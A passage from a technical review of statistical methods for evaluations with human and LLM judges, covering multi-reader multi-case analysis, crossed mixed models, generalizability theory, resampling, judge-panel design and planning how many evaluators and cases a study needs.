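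MRMCaov estimates covariances with the jackknife by default, but users can switch to the DeLong method or to unbiased estimates like Gallas's. They can treat either readers or cases as fixed, but not both. The package accepts AUCs, hit rates and correct-pass rates, and handles some missing ratings. RJafroc, another R package, offers both OR and DBM. The FDA's iMRMC is based on Gallas's approach.

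MRMCaov takes a table with one rating per row and columns for the reader, the condition, the case, the true answer and the rating. A company could load its evaluators' ratings of AI outputs without changing the software, but only if it had recorded who gave each rating.

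## Do other statistical methods already do the same job?

For average scores and win rates, other methods largely do the same job. Psychologists, education researchers and economists also collect data in which the same people judge the same materials, and they have methods that treat both the people and the materials as samples. But most of these methods need a separate number for each judgment, and an AUC is calculated from all of an evaluator's judgments together.

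One example shows how the methods differ. Suppose five evaluators score the answers of models A and B to the same 100 prompts, and A's answers average 0.2 points higher. The gap between the two scores varies because some evaluators favour A more than others do (variance 0.04), because some prompts suit A better (0.25), and because individual evaluators react differently to individual prompts (1.00). If other people judged other prompts, the variance of the average gap would be:

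$$\frac{0.04}{5} + \frac{0.25}{100} + \frac{1.00}{500} = 0.0125$$

The correct standard error is therefore about 0.11. An analyst who treated the 500 gaps as independent would get 0.05.

### Crossed mixed-effects models

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised experiments on language that treated participants as a random sample but words as fixed. If people read one list of nouns faster than one list of verbs, the cause could be those particular words. Researchers had two tests available. *F*₁ averages over the words and treats only the participants as random, while *F*₂ does the reverse. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases either test could give at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Clark's remedy combined them:

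$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

*F*₁ corresponds to an MRMC analysis with fixed cases, and *F*₂ to one with fixed evaluators. In the earlier example of evaluators who saw an LLM judge's comments, *F*₁ is 17.8 and *F*₂ is 6.7, so min *F*′ is 4.8. The Obuchowski-Rockette (OR) test gave 5.5, so Clark's rule is a little more conservative.

Mixed-effects models now do this in a single analysis. They have the same terms as the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM) model, for conditions, evaluators, cases and their interactions, but use raw scores instead of pseudovalues. For average scores, the two methods are essentially the same if the data are complete. In the example with models A and B, both would give a standard error of about 0.11 and a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.47. The interval is wide mainly because there are only five evaluators.

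AI researchers have used these models for years. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) fitted them to human ratings of language systems, and let both the average score and the effect of the system vary across workers and items.

Leaving evaluators out of the statistical model can change a study's conclusions. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed ratings of how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, from 262 annotators who each rated about 50 comments. An earlier analysis with a term for each comment but none for each annotator had found that ratings differed with characteristics such as age and gender. With both terms in the model, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, although two interactions with the wording of the comments remained. Without an annotator term, 50 ratings from one older person can look like 50 separate pieces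 of evidence about older people. Maurer and colleagues think adding the annotator term may explain the change, but their method also shrinks small effects towards zero, which may have contributed.

Mixed models don't need a reference label, and they can handle data where each evaluator judged only some of the cases. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found in simulations that, for the same total number of judgments, giving every annotator their own documents provided more statistical power than having annotators share documents.

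The standard model assumes that one judgment doesn't affect the next. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three language models accept or reject 30 research proposals in one sitting, and repeated this 200 times in shuffled order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. Li and Ding added the previous decision and the strictness of each batch to the mixed model. They also showed that simply averaging such yes-or-no decisions can bias a comparison of two groups of items, and that collecting more decisions doesn't remove the bias.

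### Generalizability theory

Education researchers use generalizability theory to find out how much an exam result depends on who marked it and which tasks the candidate was given. They first estimate a variance component for each source of variation, then predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters or tasks. The generalizability coefficient for $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters is:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ptr}}{n_t n_r}}$$

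*p* stands for the students, or whatever else the scores are meant to tell apart. The coefficient counts as error only variation that can change the students' order. A second coefficient, Φ, also counts differences in raters' strictness and tasks' difficulty. When raters are the only source of error, the two coefficients are the two versions of the intraclass correlation described earlier.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared two trained human raters with seven AI models. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails, and every rater scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The table gives the variance components for the overall scores:

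| Source of variation | People, stories | People, emails | AI, stories | AI, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Tasks | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Raters | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| Student × task | 0.093 | 0.297 | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Student × rater | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Task × rater | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| Remainder | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.311 | 0.396 |

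With two stories and two raters, the coefficient was 0.755 (0.286/0.379) for human raters and 0.646 for AI raters. For stories and emails combined, it was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. The AI raters differed less in strictness than the human raters did, but they were less consistent about which students wrote better.

The human components are rough estimates because they come from only two people, both experienced markers of this exam. The AI raters ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

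The ordinary correlation between two raters' scores on a task treats the task as fixed. In the same data, the coefficient for a single rater on a single story task was 0.750 for people and 0.540 for AI when tasks were treated as fixed. Treating tasks as random also lowered these values to 0.566 and 0.392.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the theory to LLM raters in a tutorial. All the ratings are simulated, including the human ones, so the numbers illustrate the method, not how real models behave. Three models score 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. The variance components are:

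| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Responses | 1.089 |
| Response × model | 0.154 |
| Repeated runs and other residual error | 0.108 |
| Models | 0.077 |
| Response × wording × model | 0.072 |
| Wordings | 0.053 |
| Response × wording | 0.052 |
| Wording × model | 0.009 |

When one model scored the responses repeatedly with one wording, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94. But the generalizability coefficient for a single score was 0.74 when the score could have come from other models or wordings. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while one run with each of the three models raised it to 0.87. The simulated human raters had a coefficient of 0.69 individually and 0.87 when averaged.

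Kishore also built in a preference for long answers that all three models shared. It added 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. This bias did not show up in the reliability coefficients or in the agreement with human raters. Generalizability theory counts a bias that all raters share as real differences between the responses.

### Resampling both evaluators and cases

An analyst can also imitate new studies by resampling the data, and Owen describes a simple way to do this in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007). In the example with models A and B, a computer would draw five evaluators from the original five and, separately, 100 prompts from the original 100, both with replacement. If it drew one evaluator twice and one prompt three times, that evaluator's scores for that prompt would count six times. The analyst would recalculate the result for thousands of such draws and use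 the standard deviation of those results as the standard error.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that an evaluator-prompt pair contributes nothing if the evaluator never judged that prompt. The method therefore works with sparse data, but only if the data identify each evaluator.

*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) credits McCullagh with proving that no exact bootstrap exists for crossed data. Resampling both factors usually overestimates the variance slightly. In the example, it would give a standard error of about 0.12 instead of 0.11.

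*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proved that the method works for a broad class of smooth statistics beyond averages, which should include the AUC. But the proof applies to large samples, and five evaluators is a small sample. Having few cases can cause problems too. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested ordinary bootstrap intervals, which resample only the cases, and found them too narrow in nearly all evaluations with fewer than 100 cases.

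### Standard errors clustered by prompt

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks with related questions, such as several questions about the same passage. If $s_{i,c}$ is the difference between two models' scores on question *i* in cluster *c*, and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error of the average difference is:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(\sum_{i \in c} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\right)^2}$$

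Adding up the deviations within a cluster before squaring them accounts for a model's tendency to do well or badly on related questions together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. *evalci* (2026) implements the method in a Python library. The method still relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against with fewer than a few hundred data points.

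Miller's framework treats the questions as a sample and has no term for evaluators. This works when a computer checks the answers, but not when people score them. In the example with models A and B, an analyst who treated each prompt as a cluster of five judgments would get a standard error of 0.067 and a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.33. Model A would look clearly better, although the correct interval includes zero.

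More prompts would make this worse. With 1,000 prompts and the same five evaluators, the standard error clustered by prompt would fall to 0.02, but the correct one would still be 0.09. Clustering by evaluator as well accounts for differences between evaluators, but it works best with many evaluators.

### What MRMC analysis adds

| Method | What counts as a sample | What it outputs | Reference label | Sparse data | Main weakness |
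|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed mixed model | Evaluators and cases | Difference between conditions, with an interval | Not needed for scores | Yes | No direct analysis of the AUC |
| Generalizability theory | Raters, tasks, wordings and so on | Reliability of scores, now and under other designs | Not needed | Yes, if fitted as a mixed model | Shared bias counts as signal |
| Resampling both factors | Evaluators and cases | Standard error for almost any statistic | Needed only if the statistic uses one | Yes | Unreliable with few evaluators |
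| Errors clustered by prompt | Prompts | Standard error of an average or difference | Not needed for scores | Yes | Leaves out evaluators |
| MRMC analysis (OR or DBM) | Evaluators and cases | Difference in any figure of merit, with an interval | Needed for AUC and hit rates | Partly; works best with complete data | Needs enough good and bad cases for an AUC |

A mixed model of the ratings can show that people gave higher ratings with an LLM judge's comments than without them. It can't show whether they got better at separating bad outputs from good ones, because AUC measures that and a single rating has no AUC. The OR method can, because it starts from each evaluator's AUC.

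Other figures of merit don't require MRMC methods. A hit rate is an average over bad outputs, so a mixed model for yes-or-no data can estimate it. A mixed model can also estimate d′ if the reference label is one of its predictors, and it can let both d′ and strictness vary between evaluators. Unlike the empirical AUC, the d′ estimate depends on assumed normal distributions.

Resampling can handle the AUC without that assumption, but it is risky with five evaluators. The corrected OR test kept its false-positive rate near 5% in simulations with five readers. MRMC analysis is therefore most useful for comparing AUCs when there are only a few evaluators. A mixed model is enough for comparing two AI models' average scores.

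### Are LLM judges a fixed panel or a sample?

Suppose three LLM judges score every output. Chakraborty's *Introduction to the Obuchowski-Rockette method* treats AI algorithms as fixed readers, while Kishore allows them to be fixed or random. The three models are fixed if they are themselves the measuring instrument, and random if the researcher wants to generalise to any capable model. In the tutorial's simulated data, the generalizability coefficient for four wordings and three models is 0.98 with fixed models and 0.93 with random ones.

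These positions are compatible, since Chakraborty is discussing a comparison of particular algorithms. The distinction matters for real scores. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the questions in MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and score all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. Averaged over the five judges, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 points higher than GPT-5.2. Four of the judges scored Gemini higher, while GPT-5.2 scored its own answers higher by 0.47 points.

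If the judges are fixed, the gap of 0.03 applies only to this panel, and only the prompts and answers add uncertainty. If the judges are random, the spread between them alone gives a 95% interval from about −0.32 to 0.39.

Zhu and colleagues treat the panel as fixed. If a study uses *K* judges from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$, the variance due to the choice of judges is:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{K} \times \frac{K_{\text{tot}} - K}{K_{\text{tot}} - 1}$$

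Here $\sigma^2_\gamma$ is the variance in strictness across the panel. The result is zero when the study uses every judge or when the judges take equal turns, which requires fewer scores than having all of them score every answer. With five scores per prompt, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of repeated samples when judges took turns, and in 51% when one randomly chosen judge did all the scoring.

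The case for treating LLM judges as a random sample is weak. Developers train them on overlapping data, and researchers choose well-known ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The effective number of independent votes is:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

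The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A crossed analysis can account for when judges make errors on the same cases, but adding similar judges won't remove those errors.

Results also depend on which judges are on the panel. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Using a different mix of families on the panel changed 18.5% of the pairwise results.

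In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in strictness between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval of 0.020 to 4.136. Three chosen models are therefore best treated as fixed effects, with conclusions limited to those three. A claim about LLM judges in general would need many more models.

An analyst should also treat people and models as separate populations of evaluators. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used Rasch measurement, which places rater severity and item difficulty on a common scale. They found that language models rating hate speech differed systematically from people in severity and in how they used the rating scale.

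### Can an LLM judge replace a person?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, and recommends at least three annotators and 50 to 100 cases. The analyst sets aside one person at a time and counts how often the model agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and how often the person agrees with them at least as well as the model does. A statistical test then checks whether the model's rate is no more than a margin ε below the person's. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

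Suppose the model is at least as good as one person on 80 of 100 cases, and the person is at least as good as the model on 85. The model is behind by 0.05. It succeeds against this person with a margin of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.007) but not with a margin of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers because experts cost more. The larger margin makes it easier to justify replacing an expert.

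In their experiments with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets under some form of prompting. The test needs no reference label because it uses the other people's labels as the standard. For categorical labels, the highest-scoring judge would always give the majority's answer, so a model that corrected the majority's mistakes would score lower than one that repeated them.

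The test works poorly when each person judges only a few cases. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators who each rated ten pairs, too few for the separate tests. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) designed a version for such data in *AltRA-Test*. It repeatedly resamples the cases, draws several human labels for each and replaces one with the model's label. The model passes if agreement among the labels falls by no more than a set margin. With the default panel and margin, agreement could fall from 0.60 among humans to 0.56 and the model would still pass. With the default prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations across 18 models and 20 datasets.

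The new version never uses annotators' identities, which makes it practical for many public datasets, but it also means the method cannot resample annotators. If one strict annotator supplied a third of the labels, the analysis would not account for the chance that a different group would have been less strict.

Arawjo's software, evalstats, tests whether conditions differ. It takes a spreadsheet of scores, chooses tests and intervals to suit the type and amount of data, and can use a random sample of human labels to correct an LLM judge's scores. Arawjo argues that researchers should make this correction even if the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations with rating scales, tests on uncorrected scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias towards one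 condition can look significant.

In one simulated example, scores from a judge biased towards long texts showed no benefit from instructions to write plainly (−0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98). The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83. Correcting its scores with those labels gave a benefit of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. This correction treats the human labels as the truth. If several people label each output, Arawjo expects researchers to combine their labels into a mean or median, so the interval does not account for the different labels other people might have given the same outputs.

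## How many evaluators and how many cases does a study need?

A study needs more evaluators if they respond very differently from one another to the condition, and more cases if the result depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose. In the second situation, adding evaluators helps little. Researchers can use the Obuchowski-Rockette (OR) model to estimate both sources of uncertainty from a small study, then use those estimates to plan a larger one.

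### What extra evaluators and extra cases achieve

In the earlier example, five evaluators looked for factual errors with and without an LLM judge's comments. The variance of their average gain splits into three parts. *J* is the number of evaluators, and σ²<sub>τR</sub>, which measures how much their personal responses to the comments vary, is 0.000125:

| Source | Formula | Value | What reduces it |
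|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' personal responses to the comments | 2σ²<sub>τR</sub>/*J* | 0.00005 | More evaluators |
| Luck with the answers that all evaluators share | 2(Cov2 − Cov3) | 0.00020 | More answers |
| Individual reactions to particular answers | 2(Var − Cov1 − Cov2 + Cov3)/*J* | 0.00004 | More of either |

The total is 0.00029, which gives the standard error of 0.0170 found earlier. Extra evaluators leave the largest part, shared luck, unchanged.

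Suppose the company used 250 answers, half of them with errors. The table shows the benefit of expanding the study. The last column is the statistical power, here the chance of a significant result if the true gain is 0.04.

| Evaluators | Answers | Judgments | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 2,500 | 0.0170 | 63% |
| 10 | 250 | 5,000 | 0.0157 | 72% |
| 20 | 250 | 10,000 | 0.0149 | 76% |
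| Unlimited | 250 | Unlimited | 0.0141 | 81% |
| 5 | 500 | 5,000 | 0.0130 | 84% |
| 10 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.0116 | 93% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0105 | 94% |

Doubling the number of answers helps more than adding any number of evaluators.

These figures assume that Var and the three covariances halve when the number of cases doubles, while σ²<sub>τR</sub> stays the same. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, make this assumption and report that it held approximately in simulations. (Their text calls the error terms "directly proportional" to the number of cases, but their formulas correctly make them inversely proportional.)

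### When more evaluators help more

Doubling the evaluators halves the part of the variance that comes from personal responses, and doubling the cases halves the part that comes from shared luck. Either change halves the remaining part. For the same number of judgments, extra evaluators are therefore the better choice if:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\tau R}}{J} > \text{Cov2} - \text{Cov3}$$

In the example, the left side is 0.000025 and the right side is 0.0001, so adding answers is better than adding evaluators. If σ²<sub>τR</sub> were 0.001, the standard error would be 0.0253. Using ten evaluators would lower it to 0.0205, while doubling the number of answers would lower it only to 0.0228.

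The same reasoning applies to average scores. In the earlier comparison of models A and B, five evaluators scored answers to 100 prompts, and differences between evaluators accounted for 0.008 of the total variance of 0.0125. Doubling the number of evaluators to ten would reduce the standard error from 0.11 to 0.087, while doubling the number of prompts to 200 would reduce it only to 0.101.

Medical studies differ in how much luck their readers share. Hillis and Schartz cite 20 imaging comparisons in which the correlation for Cov2 was at most 0.014 higher than the correlation for Cov3, and sometimes lower. With so little shared luck, extra readers would usually help more than extra cases. But all 20 comparisons used the same 529 cases and one of two groups of six readers, so they are weak evidence about other studies. In the MRI study of aortic dissection described earlier, the difference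 between the two correlations was 0.131, close to the 0.125 in the example with the LLM judge's comments.

Hillis and Schartz expect the difference to be close to zero when two conditions are very similar. A comparison of two nearly identical interfaces may therefore mainly need more evaluators, while a comparison of two language models may depend more on which prompts happen to be sampled.

### The mix of good and bad outputs

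The assumption that the error terms halve also requires the extra cases to have the same mix of good and bad outputs. As with d′, having only a few bad outputs makes an AUC imprecise. For planning, Hillis and Schartz give a formula by Obuchowski for the variance of one evaluator's AUC, where *R* is the number of good outputs per bad one:

$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{0.0099\,e^{-a^2/2}}{n_{\text{bad}}}\left[5a^2 + 8 + \frac{a^2 + 8}{R}\right], \qquad a = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

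For an evaluator with an AUC of 0.85, the formula gives:

| Bad outputs | Good outputs | Var | Standard deviation of the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.00098 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 190 | 0.0065 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 380 | 0.0064 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 380 | 0.0033 | 0.057 |

Adding 190 good outputs to a study with only 10 bad ones barely reduces the variance. A researcher must find 10 more bad outputs to halve it.

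The formula is only a rough guide. For the aortic dissection study, it gives a variance of 0.00109, while the data gave 0.00080, so the formula would have led to a larger study than necessary.

### What happens when an analysis ignores who gave each rating

Pandita and colleagues studied the number of ratings needed for a reliable comparison in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used three datasets that identify the person behind each rating:

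| Dataset | Cases | People | Who rated what |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 350 conversations, rated for safety | 123 | Everyone rated every conversation |
| Toxicity | 107,620 social media comments | 17,280 | The same people rated each batch of 20 |
| D3code | 4,554 items, rated for offensiveness | 4,309, from 21 countries | People rated different numbers of items |

Their simulations drew cases and people from these datasets with replacement, and treated the resulting human ratings as the standard. "Model A" was a second draw of people's ratings of the same cases, and "Model B" was a third, with a fraction ε of its ratings changed at random. A is better than B by construction, so a good study should detect the difference.

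Pandita and colleagues drew the ratings in three ways:

- S1 draws people and cases separately, and uses each chosen person's ratings of all the chosen cases. A strict person is therefore strict throughout the simulated study.
- S2 draws a new group of people for each case, from those who rated it. One person's strictness affects only some of the cases, so it tends to average out.
- S3 draws whole batches, then draws cases and people within each batch.

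S1 suits DICES, and S3 suits Toxicity. S2 ignores the links between one person's ratings of different cases.

The table shows the smallest number of ratings that gave a p-value below 0.05 when ε was 0.3. "Accuracy" compares the majority label from each model with the majority label from people. Mean absolute error (MAE) measures how far a model's ratings of each case are from people's.

| Data and method | Ratings needed, accuracy | p | Ratings per case | Ratings needed, MAE | Ratings per case |
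|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, people tracked (S1) | 5,000 | 0.045 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| DICES, people not tracked (S2) | 5,000 | 0.019 | 40 | 1,000 | 40 |
| D3code, people not tracked (S2) | 10,000 | 0.018 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity, batches ignored (S2) | 500 | 0.035 | 1 | 500 | 9 |
| Toxicity, batches respected (S3) | 2,500 | 0.009 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 |

On DICES, accounting for which person gave each rating raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045 with the same 5,000 ratings. On Toxicity, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The exact increase is uncertain because Pandita and colleagues tested only a few totals, with none between 1,000 and 2,500.

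The difference between the two analyses was more serious when model B was closer to model A. At ε = 0.2, the untracked analysis of DICES needed 25,000 ratings to detect a difference in accuracy, while the tracked analysis did not detect one even with 50,000. A researcher who used the untracked analysis to plan a study could spend a large budget and still have little chance of a clear answer.

These simulations are only weak evidence about how many ratings a particular study needs. They simulated models by adding noise to people's ratings, then tested how well these noisy ratings matched other people's ratings. A study in which people score the outputs of two language models has a different structure.

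The best number of ratings per case may also depend on how many raters a dataset has, since drawing 100 ratings of a case from five raters only repeats the same five opinions. When Pandita and colleagues reduced DICES to five raters, its results resembled those for Toxicity.

### More cases, or more ratings of each case?

Two prominent papers give opposite advice on whether researchers with a fixed budget should collect many ratings of a few cases or a few ratings of many cases.

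*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) recommends many ratings per case. Homan and colleagues used the Variance Estimation Toolkit, open-source software that simulates ratings from a pool of people and two models, one slightly worse than the other, and estimates how often a study of a given size would detect the difference. They fitted the simulated ratings to real datasets, then varied the number of cases and ratings. For the same total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per case could give more reliable results than rating more cases fewer times each. With 1,000 cases, finding a significant difference in mean absolute error required at least 25 ratings per case.

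*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends one rating per case. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, from 15 systems for English–German and 13 for English–Chinese. Three translators rated every system's version of each document. Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings and compared them in pairs. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs in which every significant difference between systems in one study has the same direction in the other. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings of half as many documents.

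Three differences between the papers explain most of the conflict.

Riley and colleagues used average score as the metric for ranking systems. For an average, rating a new case usually improves the estimate more than rating an old one again, because it reduces the error from both the choice of cases and the noise in the ratings. In the example with models A and B, the five evaluators all compared the models on the same 100 prompts. If each had judged a different 100, the total variance would have fallen from 0.0125 to 0.0105 with no extra judgments.

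MAE behaves differently because noise in the ratings hides the difference between the models. Suppose people's ratings of each case have a standard deviation of 1. Model A's ratings follow the same distribution, while model B's are half a point off on average. With one rating per case from people and from each model, the average error is 1.13 for A and 1.20 for B. With 100 ratings per case, the errors are 0.11 and 0.50. If people and each model give 2,500 ratings in total, the difference between the models' errors is about 3 standard errors from zero with one rating per case and about 12 with 100 ratings per case, even though the study then has only 25 cases.

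Homan and colleagues also tested a metric called Wins, the share of cases on which one model is closer to people's average rating than the other. For Wins, more cases with fewer ratings each gave lower p-values. A small change in a case's average often leaves the winner unchanged, so extra ratings per case help less.

Homan and colleagues treated all ratings as independent, as if each person rated at most one case. In their simulations, 2,500 ratings therefore represent 2,500 people, however the researcher divides them among cases. Riley and colleagues had seven translators for one language pair and six for the other, so a second rating of a document came from someone already in the study.

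In a fully crossed study, the number of ratings per case equals the number of evaluators. In the DICES analysis that tracks individual people, 5,000 ratings at 40 per case means that 40 people each rated 125 conversations. At one per case, a single person would rate all 5,000. Part of the advantage of more ratings per case in that analysis therefore comes from having more people.

**What counts as a replication.** Riley and colleagues simulated studies to compare one rating per document with two. Each simulated study had a new selection of documents but used ratings from the same small group of translators. Their result shows that differences between documents mattered more than differences between those translators. In the simulations by Homan and colleagues, each replication has new cases and new ratings from a large population. Riley and colleagues also had only three ratings per document,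 so they couldn't test whether 25 or 100 would help.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best way to allocate ratings depends on the study's objective. If the goal is to compare average scores or win rates, the budget should usually go to more cases, provided there are enough evaluators. Studying how opinions about each output are distributed requires many ratings per output.

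LLM judges involve similar trade-offs. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that adding judges improved a ranking when the total number of comparisons was large, but could make it worse when the total was small, because each judge then made too few comparisons.

### Giving evaluators different cases

If one rating per case is enough, not every evaluator has to judge every case. In the split-plot design mentioned earlier, each group of evaluators judges only its own set of cases, under every condition.

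The table applies this to the example with the LLM judge's comments. The first four designs all use 5,000 judgments.

| Design | Evaluators | Answers | Answers per evaluator | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 10 | 250 | 250 | 0.0157 |
| Fully crossed | 5 | 500 | 500 | 0.0130 |
| Two groups of five evaluators | 10 | 500 | 250 | 0.0120 |
| Different answers for each evaluator | 10 | 2,500 | 250 | 0.0081 |
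| Fully crossed, 10,000 judgments | 10 | 500 | 500 | 0.0116 |

Two groups of five people, each judging a different half of the 500 answers, give an estimate almost as precise as ten people who all judge the full 500, with half the work. Because the groups judge different answers, some of the random error from the choice of answers averages out.

Giving each evaluator different answers is even more precise, but the company would need reference labels for 2,500 answers instead of 500. *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) proved that the same trade-off applies in radiology. For the same number of readers and readings, a split-plot study is more precise than a fully crossed one, but it needs more patients with a verified diagnosis. Splitting is cheaper for studies that use average scores or win rates, because these don't require reference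 labels, and new prompts and outputs often cost little compared with people's time.

Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis, in *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*, compared the resources that different designs require. Their measure of statistical efficiency is 1 for the design with two groups:

| Design | Readers | Patients | Total readings | Readings per reader | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
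| Two groups | 6 | 120 | 720 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Three groups | 9 | 120 | 720 | 80 | 1.20 |
| Four groups | 12 | 120 | 720 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Fully crossed, fewer patients | 6 | 60 | 720 | 120 | 0.83 |
| Fully crossed, all patients | 6 | 120 | 1,440 | 240 | 1.16 |
| Different readers for each scan | 12 | 120 | 1,440 | 120 | 0.90 |

The designs with three and four groups are more efficient partly because they have more readers. In the fairest comparison, between the two designs with six readers and 720 readings, splitting raises the efficiency from 0.83 to 1.

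Obuchowski and colleagues also tested three ways to analyse split-plot data, two based on the OR method and one on Gallas's. In simulations with the Roe-Metz model, all three had false-positive rates slightly below the intended 5%, and their power was nearly identical. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time. In a real study of software for detecting breast cancer, the three methods gave p-values of 0.079, 0.068 and 0.064 for the same difference of 0.0076 in AUC. Researchers can therefore choose whichever method is most convenient. The *MRMCaov* package handles nested and partially paired designs, and Chen and colleagues validated the FDA's iMRMC software for split-plot studies.

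The analysis has to match the groups. In one of the OR versions, the test statistic is:

$$F = \frac{MS(T)}{MS(TR) + r\max(\text{Cov2} - \text{Cov3},\, 0)}$$

Here *r* is the number of evaluators per group, not the total, because only evaluators in the same group judge the same cases and so share the sampling error from those cases. MS(TR) is now the variation between evaluators within groups. If each evaluator has different cases, no evaluators share this error, and the test becomes a paired t-test on the evaluators' differences.

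Crowdsourced datasets often have a similar structure without anyone planning it. In Toxicity, for example, the same few people rated each batch of 20 comments. The fivefold increase in the number of ratings needed shows why it is dangerous to analyse batches as if each comment had its own independent raters. When the overlaps are irregular, a mixed model is more practical.

### Keep the comparison within evaluators and cases

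Splitting works only if each evaluator still judges their cases under both conditions. In the example with five evaluators and 250 answers, the standard error is 0.0170. With the same 2,500 judgments, it would rise to 0.0270 if each condition had its own five evaluators, because differences in general skill would no longer cancel out, and to 0.0292 if each condition had its own 250 answers.

Riley and colleagues found the same advantage in real ratings. Having one translator rate all the systems' versions of a document about doubled the stability of the English–German rankings, compared with assigning translations without restriction. For cases, *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) warns that testing two models on different items confounds differences between the models with differences in item difficulty.

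A study of new instructions may need a separate group of evaluators for each version, because a person who has read a detailed definition of harm can't go back to judging without it. Separate groups can require more readings, as Hillis and Schartz show using the aortic dissection data. A study with separate readers would need 10 readers for each of the two types of scan and 135 patients, or 2,700 readings. A fully crossed study with the same power would need eight readers, each reading both types of scan for 134 patients, or 2,144 readings.

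Riley and colleagues also tested whether giving evaluators equal workloads makes rankings more stable. It did for English–German, but it made them less stable for English–Chinese. The English–Chinese translators agreed less about individual documents but more about the overall ranking, so studies in which one person did most of the rating tended to reach the same result. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, together with clear guidelines and training to reduce differences between raters.

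### Planning a study from pilot data

Hillis and Schartz's method can be used as follows:

1. Run a fully crossed pilot and estimate σ²<sub>τR</sub>, Var, Cov1 and Cov2 − Cov3 with OR software.
2. Choose the smallest difference, *d*, that would matter in practice.
3. For each possible number of evaluators, *J*, and cases, *K*, calculate:

$$D = \sigma^2_{\tau R} + \frac{K_0}{K}\left[\text{Var} - \text{Cov1} + (J-1)\max(\text{Cov2} - \text{Cov3},\, 0)\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{J d^2}{2D}$$

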